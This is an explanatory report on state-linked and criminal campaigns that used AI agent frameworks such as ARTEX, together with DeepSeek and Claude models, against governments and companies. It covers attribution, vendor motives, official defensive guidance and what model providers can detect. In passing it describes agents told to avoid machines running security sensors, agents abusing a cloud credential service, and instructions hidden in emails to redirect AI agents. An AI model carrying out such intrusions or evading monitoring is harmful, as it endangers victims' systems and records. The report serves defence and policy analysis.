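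The server held more than a dozen gigabytes of tools, stolen files and agent logs from April to October. IntelFusions' *Exposed spy server reveals theft of Tajik defence files* (2026) describes months of access to Tajikistan's national railway. The operator also used one railway employee's login to take more than 2,000 documents addressed to or routed through the country's Defense Ministry.

On its own, the use of a DeepSeek model to spy on Central Asian governments would have made China an obvious suspect, particularly as Bitdefender had just described a China-linked campaign against governments in the same region, also with some help from AI. The operator's use of Russian would have pointed to Russia instead, but many people across Central Asia speak Russian, and Silent Lynx has itself attacked Russian government agencies.

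CloudSEK tied the server to Silent Lynx with high confidence because of the code in its implants. It has only medium confidence in the link to Kazakhstan. The operator usually connected through Tor, which conceals a user's location, but on October 2 logged in from a home internet connection in Kazakhstan. Four minutes later, the operator switched to a service that hid the location again.

Attackers sometimes route their traffic through other people's home connections, so even this is not proof. But the quick correction suggests a genuine mistake. Nothing comparable is publicly known about Vapor Panda's operator or the people behind the education campaign.

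All recorded logins and messages to the agent fell between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Kazakhstan time. Those hours would fit a working day about as well in Tajikistan or Uzbekistan, where the group had victims. Antoniuk adds that the findings do not establish any connection to the Kazakh government, so in this case, too, the evidence does not show that a state ordered the attacks.

*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent to Launch Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Eswar, 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used the same combination of Hermes and DeepSeek three months earlier, so the combination evidently does not show what language an attacker speaks. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are hardly better clues, because North Korean groups use ARTEX, and The Hacker News found that copies of CyberStrikeAI remained available after ThreatBook withdrew it.

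### What China, DeepSeek and the victims have said

A week before CrowdStrike published its Vapor Panda report, Greig reported that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had denied any knowledge of the earlier ARTEX attacks. This is different from denying that Chinese hackers were involved. The ministry does not appear to have responded to the Vapor Panda report.

The Chinese government was blunter in August about a different case, in which the US Justice Department and the FBI had seized web domains they said Chinese state hackers were using. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes spokesperson Lin Jian as saying that the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong". Lin also said that China opposes hacking, and he accused the US of attacking Chinese infrastructure. A government would probably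 say much the same whether or not the accusation was true, so such denials are weak evidence either way.

Bot Mutiny's coverage of the Vapor Panda case includes no comment from DeepSeek. DeepSeek could probably tell investigators who paid for the account only if the group bought access directly from the company.

Few victims can confirm anything publicly, because CrowdStrike and Kaspersky left most of them unnamed. ConnectWise did publish its attackers' addresses, and Microsoft found a match that links the attack to Storm-0940. That match doesn't tie the group to China, so Microsoft's claim that Storm-0940 is aligned with the Chinese state has to rest on other evidence.

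The Greek cybersecurity chief's statement about the Foreign Ministry comes closest to a government confirming CrowdStrike's account, but it covers one victim out of more than 200 and may rely on CrowdStrike. American officials have tied ARTEX to breaches at the CIA and the FBI, but those are different break-ins. No government is known to have confirmed Kaspersky's finding about the education campaign.

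### What the companies stand to gain

CrowdStrike reports that the operator told agents to look for machines without the Falcon sensor, which the company sells. This detail flatters CrowdStrike because it suggests that the attacker wanted to avoid its product. On October 30, the day after the report, CrowdStrike announced on its blog that it was expanding its hunt for intruders to cover AI, and promoted a product that shows what agents do on a customer's machines.

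These interests give CrowdStrike a reason to make attacks by AI agents look large and Falcon look effective. They are a good reason to be careful with the claim that about 70 percent of the targets showed signs of a successful intrusion. They cast much less doubt on the link to China, because CrowdStrike could sell Falcon just as easily as protection against Russian or Iranian hackers.

Microsoft has a different interest because attackers were getting into its customers' cloud accounts, and a state-aligned group with AI agents is a less embarrassing explanation than poorly protected accounts. But Microsoft also does business in China, so it has some reason to be careful about accusing the Chinese state.

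Uneven reporting is a bigger problem. American security companies rarely publish on espionage by the United States or its allies, so the public record can exaggerate China's share of the world's hacking even if every report on a Chinese group is accurate.

Kaspersky is harder for American readers to judge. In 2024, the US Commerce Department banned the company from selling its software in the United States, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on a dozen of its executives. The government feared that Russia could use the software to collect data from American computers or interfere with them. Kaspersky denied being a threat. The ban did not rest on a finding that Kaspersky's research was false, so it is no reason to reject the technical evidence from Africa and Latin America. But it does make American agencies less likely to vouch for that evidence.

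Kaspersky's December report on CoughingDown described spying on Russian government agencies, an awkward subject for both Russia and China. That is some evidence against the suspicion that Kaspersky, as a Russian company, goes easy on China because the two countries have close relations, although "Chinese-speaking" is the more diplomatic phrase. In the education case, Kaspersky's commercial interest was in promoting its research on AI attacks. The headline of its announcement, as CNews ran it, advertises the "first detailed" analysis of an AI-automated attack and does not mention China.

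CrowdStrike and Kaspersky investigated different campaigns, so neither confirms the other's attribution, even though an American company and a Russian one are unlikely to have coordinated their findings.

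## What companies and governments did in response

Nobody has publicly named the people who directed these attacks, so most of the response has been advice to possible victims. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI announced no arrests or charges with its December 5 notice. In September, *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argued that AI was making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. The lack of arrests is weak evidence for this, because American prosecutors could rarely reach hackers in China even before hackers used AI agents. Some attacks may even have become easier to detect, because agents make so many requests that ordinary monitoring noticed the one at DIVD within 15 minutes.

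### Replacing keys and limiting permissions

Cornelißen calls CrowdStrike's recommendations after the Vapor Panda campaign unspectacular, and most of them address a mistake that the agents exploited.

The company advises replacing signing keys and service logins after any possible leak, including those in old backups and exported files. The Greek government body could not have retrieved the 2022 file, but new keys would have made it useless. Because organizations often don't know that a file has leaked, replacing keys on a schedule is safer. If the Greek body had replaced its keys every year, the stolen ones would have stopped working by the end of 2023.

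In its December notice, the FBI recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that permit only a specific task. Short lifetimes protect better against old leaks than against a current intruder. A credential that expires after an hour is useless to someone who later finds it in an old file, but an agent already inside the network can use it within seconds.

CrowdStrike also tells companies to make sure their applications check the signature on every login statement. The fix is often small, but a large company first has to find the applications that need it. The FBI warned in November that ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, programs for employees and the servers behind mobile apps.

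A machine rented from a cloud provider can get its login details from an internal service, so administrators don't have to store a password on it. Zorz writes that the agent at the pharmaceutical company reached this service through a flaw in an application. CrowdStrike recommends using a newer version of the service, which has an extra check that usually stops this kind of misuse. It also recommends giving each cloud account only the permissions it needs, so that stolen login details don't give control over thousands of machines.

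Tighter permissions would have helped ConnectWise's customers less. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* describes attacks of this kind as logging in rather than breaking in. The backup application needed access to mail and files to work, but it had no obvious need to change administrator roles. Microsoft saw the agents change those roles in some tenants.

CrowdStrike's advice to update internet-facing machines, especially Linux servers that have been running for years, fits the published cases least well. The Greek intrusion relied on old keys, and no update existed yet for the Zammad flaws when the attacker used them against DIVD. But CrowdStrike has described only a few of Vapor Panda's intrusions in detail, and missing updates may have mattered more in the others.

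Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to look for Windows computers without CrowdStrike's sensor and concentrate on those, which is the best argument for monitoring every machine. A competitor's product would also close that gap. The FBI's November alert also lists attempts, blocked by security software, to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage a Windows network.

### Which weaknesses to fix first

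Many organizations sort known flaws by severity and work down the list. The FBI now advises them to start with weaknesses that lie on a path to important systems, because agents quickly combine several small mistakes.

Suppose a city library knows of two security flaws. One scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity and affects a lobby display that isn't connected to anything else. The other scores 5 and exposes a password on the room-booking page. The library's list of flaws puts the display first, but the booking page is far more dangerous because someone reused that password for the server that holds every borrower's address.

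An agent would probably try the password elsewhere, which a human intruder might not have bothered to do. So the library has to know how its systems are connected, and that takes more work than reading a list of scores.

### The pattern of an agent's requests

Attackers who use agent frameworks give up stealth for speed, as Zorz (2026) writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*. Defenders can treat a burst of varied requests, followed within seconds by changed versions of the ones that failed, as a warning sign. The FBI's December notice lists both patterns.

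For example, a hotel's website might receive 60 requests in half a minute for the booking page, the staff login, an old price list and the service behind the hotel's phone app. Twelve fail, and seconds later the website receives those twelve again, one with the date in a different format and another with a missing field filled in.

Attacks carried out by hand rarely look like this. CrowdStrike estimates that a human intruder issues up to 40 commands an hour, or one every 90 seconds, and much of that time goes to reading the last result. At 1,500 commands an hour, agents issue one every 2.4 seconds. People also tend to follow one lead at a time, while a framework can assign a dozen leads to a dozen worker agents.

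Ordinary software can produce part of this pattern. A search engine may request many different pages quickly, but it doesn't correct the requests that fail. A faulty phone app may repeat a failed request hundreds of times without changing it. Rapid requests combined with corrections after failures suggest an agent, although it could belong to the hotel's own staff or to a tester the hotel has hired.

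This sign also doesn't reveal attackers who make few errors. Vapor Panda's agent could use the stolen keys to log in to the Greek mail server as an administrator, so it may have produced few errors. CISA therefore tells organizations to look for other signs, such as security tools that have stopped working and machines that send out unusual traffic. A mail server that suddenly contacts an unfamiliar address deserves attention whether or not an agent is responsible.

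### Acting on the alarm

The FBI wants organizations to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have people review these actions afterwards. DIVD's case shows why, because its volunteers took 19 hours to react to the alarm. Automatic isolation might not have saved the helpdesk server, which the agent reportedly controlled within 12 minutes, but it would probably have protected the systems the agent reached later.

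Automatic isolation is riskier where people depend on a system at every moment. A false alarm that disconnects a laptop wastes someone's afternoon, but disconnecting a hospital's patient records could endanger lives. Such places can more easily follow CISA's advice, which is to decide in advance who may take which emergency measures and to test those measures, though someone must still be available to carry them out.

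Small organizations may struggle even to read all this guidance. Microsoft estimates that its November 25 article on ARTEX takes half an hour to read, and acting on it takes much longer. Four days later, *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) advertised a Microsoft product that addresses this problem by turning an article about a threat into checks, detection rules and a list of fixes.

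### The FBI's alert of November 13

The FBI warned in its first alert on ARTEX that the software was still in use through copies, archived versions and the paid edition, ARTEX PRO. The bureau listed ten affected sectors, including banks, governments, hospitals and law firms. It said the agents' traffic was noisy enough to set off alarms, but warned that attackers may reach their goal before defenders can coordinate a response.

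YAC News points out that most of the alert's details about specific cases come from companies. The bureau's account of the ConnectWise attack came from Microsoft, as did its statement that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. For the South Korean thefts, the bureau relied on CrowdStrike, Zscaler and CERT-EU, the team that handles cyberattacks on the European Union's institutions. The alert therefore does little to independently confirm what the companies had published.

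The FBI warning exists in two versions. In one, the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers' tenants. The other, published on November 19 by a Kansas news site as Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only "attempted sign-ins". That wording is closer to what Microsoft found, so it is probably a correction.

The Cloud Security Alliance warned about the copy of ARTEX with a hidden backdoor, though YAC News mentions that copy in the same sentence as the FBI's findings.

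The December 5 notice includes about 100 internet addresses that attackers had used. The FBI tells organizations to check each address before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses and an attacker's old one may now belong to a harmless business. The FBI also warns organizations that use AI agents that attackers can hide instructions in emails or invoices the agents read. It says these agents should therefore not be able to make payments or change records without a person's approval.

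### CISA and agencies abroad

CISA said in its alert of November 30 that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving agent frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. The article also lists incidents reported in the same weeks at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, but these did not necessarily involve agents.

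On December 1, FBI director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, a six-step program to help organizations prepare for attacks and report them faster (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Early reports can help other victims, much as the addresses that ConnectWise published helped Microsoft identify its attackers.

Canada's cybersecurity agency contributed to CISA's alert and published its own. Britain's agency titled its notice "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster", which also sums up the American advice. Switzerland's agency, which had warned about CyberStrikeAI by name, has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup. South Korea's Financial Services Commission warned the victims' customers about scams in October.

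These agencies largely agree on what to do. None of their advice requires an organization to buy its own AI, though the FBI suggests regular automated testing.

### What a model's host can see and stop

The company hosting a model can receive an unusually full record of an attack, including the operator's goals, the machines found so far and the errors returned, because the framework resends many of its notes to the model at each step.

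A company that hosts an AI model can refuse a request, close the account and warn the victims. Paul, Weiss notes that after the 2025 campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts involved, told the authorities and other companies, and expanded its detection of such attacks.

Hosts find it much harder to tell whether a customer has permission to attack a target, because an authorized tester and a spy can make exactly the same requests. The choice of targets can be a clue. A consultant rarely tests several foreign ministries within the same two weeks, but a customer who attacks a single bank may well be working for that bank.

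Anthropic described further misuse of Claude in a September 2026 threat report. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), attackers used Claude to gather information and prepare a break-in at a North African government's technology authority. The attack exposed more than 300,000 national identity records and data from over 500,000 companies. Other customers used Claude for surveillance and for political influence campaigns.

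Anthropic says it disrupted most of these campaigns but acknowledges it needs better detection and prevention. The North African case shows the limits of closing accounts, since doing so doesn't recover records an attacker has already copied. The models' own safeguards also gave limited protection in the cases examined in Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*.

Attackers can also use more than one AI provider. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Hunt.io discovered in June, in which attackers used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model against governments and financial companies. Even if Anthropic had closed their accounts immediately, the attackers could have kept using DeepSeek. To cut off such customers completely, providers would have to share what they know about them, which an American company and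 a Chinese one are unlikely to do.

### Whether DeepSeek could have stopped Vapor Panda

DeepSeek runs its models as a paid service, but it has also published the weights of many of them, and anyone with these files can run the models without an account. DeepSeek's ability to see or stop an attack depends on whether the attacker uses its service or runs the model elsewhere.

| How the attacker reaches the model | Who receives the requests | Who can cut off access |
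|---|---|---|
| Own account with the developer | developer | developer |
| Account with a reseller | reseller, and usually the developer | reseller, or the developer by blocking requests |
| Another customer's stolen key | developer | developer or the key's owner |
| Downloaded weights | whoever runs the machine | no model company |

It is not publicly known which of these applied to Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike's phrase "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM" may suggest that the group paid for DeepSeek as a service, but it could also describe a commercial company's model that the group had downloaded.

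The amount of use doesn't settle the question either. One intrusion's 1.4 billion input tokens over the 11 days average roughly 1,500 a second, which a single server with several data-center chips could handle. Many such intrusions at once would need more hardware, but an intelligence service could afford it. The paid service still seems more likely, because it is cheap and takes no effort to set up.

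If the group used downloaded weights, DeepSeek had no account to close or records to search. A company that rented out the server could still switch it off if someone reported what it was being used for, but the group could then move the same weights to another server. Publishing weights has large benefits too, since hospitals and other organizations can use a model without sending their data to anyone.

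### The argument over publishing attack tools

The FBI's advice supports the case for tools like ARTEX. In its December notice, the bureau noted that most organizations hire penetration testers only occasionally, and that such tests measure how well an organization withstands attacks carried out at human speed. It recommended automated testing to find dangerous routes through a network before attackers do. A free agent framework makes such testing affordable even for a small hospital.

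Defenders have some advantages when they use an AI agent to test their own systems. A hospital, for example, can give the agent a full list of its machines and run the test every night, while an attacker has to find those machines from outside. Public code also helps investigators. ReversingLabs could sort the many versions of ARTEX into families, and CrowdStrike published traces of the tool for defenders to search for. Both would have had less evidence if each attacker had used a private framework.

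Criminals started using ARTEX within about five weeks of its release. A hospital that ran it on the first day would still have needed time to understand the results, get approval for changes and make them without interrupting care. It would also have had to fix every weakness that mattered, because an attacker needs only one. Hospitals that had never heard of ARTEX faced the new attackers without any benefit from it.

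The same argument broke out in March 2021, when GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers while criminals were breaking into thousands of them. After many researchers protested, GitHub revised its rules to allow security tools that also have criminal uses, but kept the right to restrict them during an attack.

The benefits and harms are hard to compare because the benefits are less visible. A stolen database may make the news, but a company that uses ARTEX to find and fix a flaw has little reason to announce it. It is also unclear how much harm any single tool causes, since attackers have others to choose from.

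Still, hundreds of ARTEX consoles appeared within weeks, which suggests that many people will install a finished framework even if they would not write one. Releasing such a tool to verified testers first would therefore probably have given defenders some extra time, perhaps a few months. It would also have disadvantaged students and small organizations that could not easily prove who they were.

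### What withdrawal achieved

Withdrawing ARTEX in October did little to limit its use. About nine in ten of the exposed consoles Intezer counted first appeared after the withdrawal, and the FBI was still warning about the tool in December. ThreatBook withdrew CyberStrikeAI too recently to judge the effect.

Both withdrawals also left honest testers without an official free version, so they now have to rely on copies from strangers, as criminals do.

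Withdrawing ARTEX earlier might have worked better. Probably fewer than 50 ARTEX consoles were exposed at the end of August, compared with 831 by the time the developer acted. Most people had not yet heard of the tool, so fewer would have kept a copy. But the first public evidence of attacks came in late September, so there was no publicly known reason to withdraw it in August.
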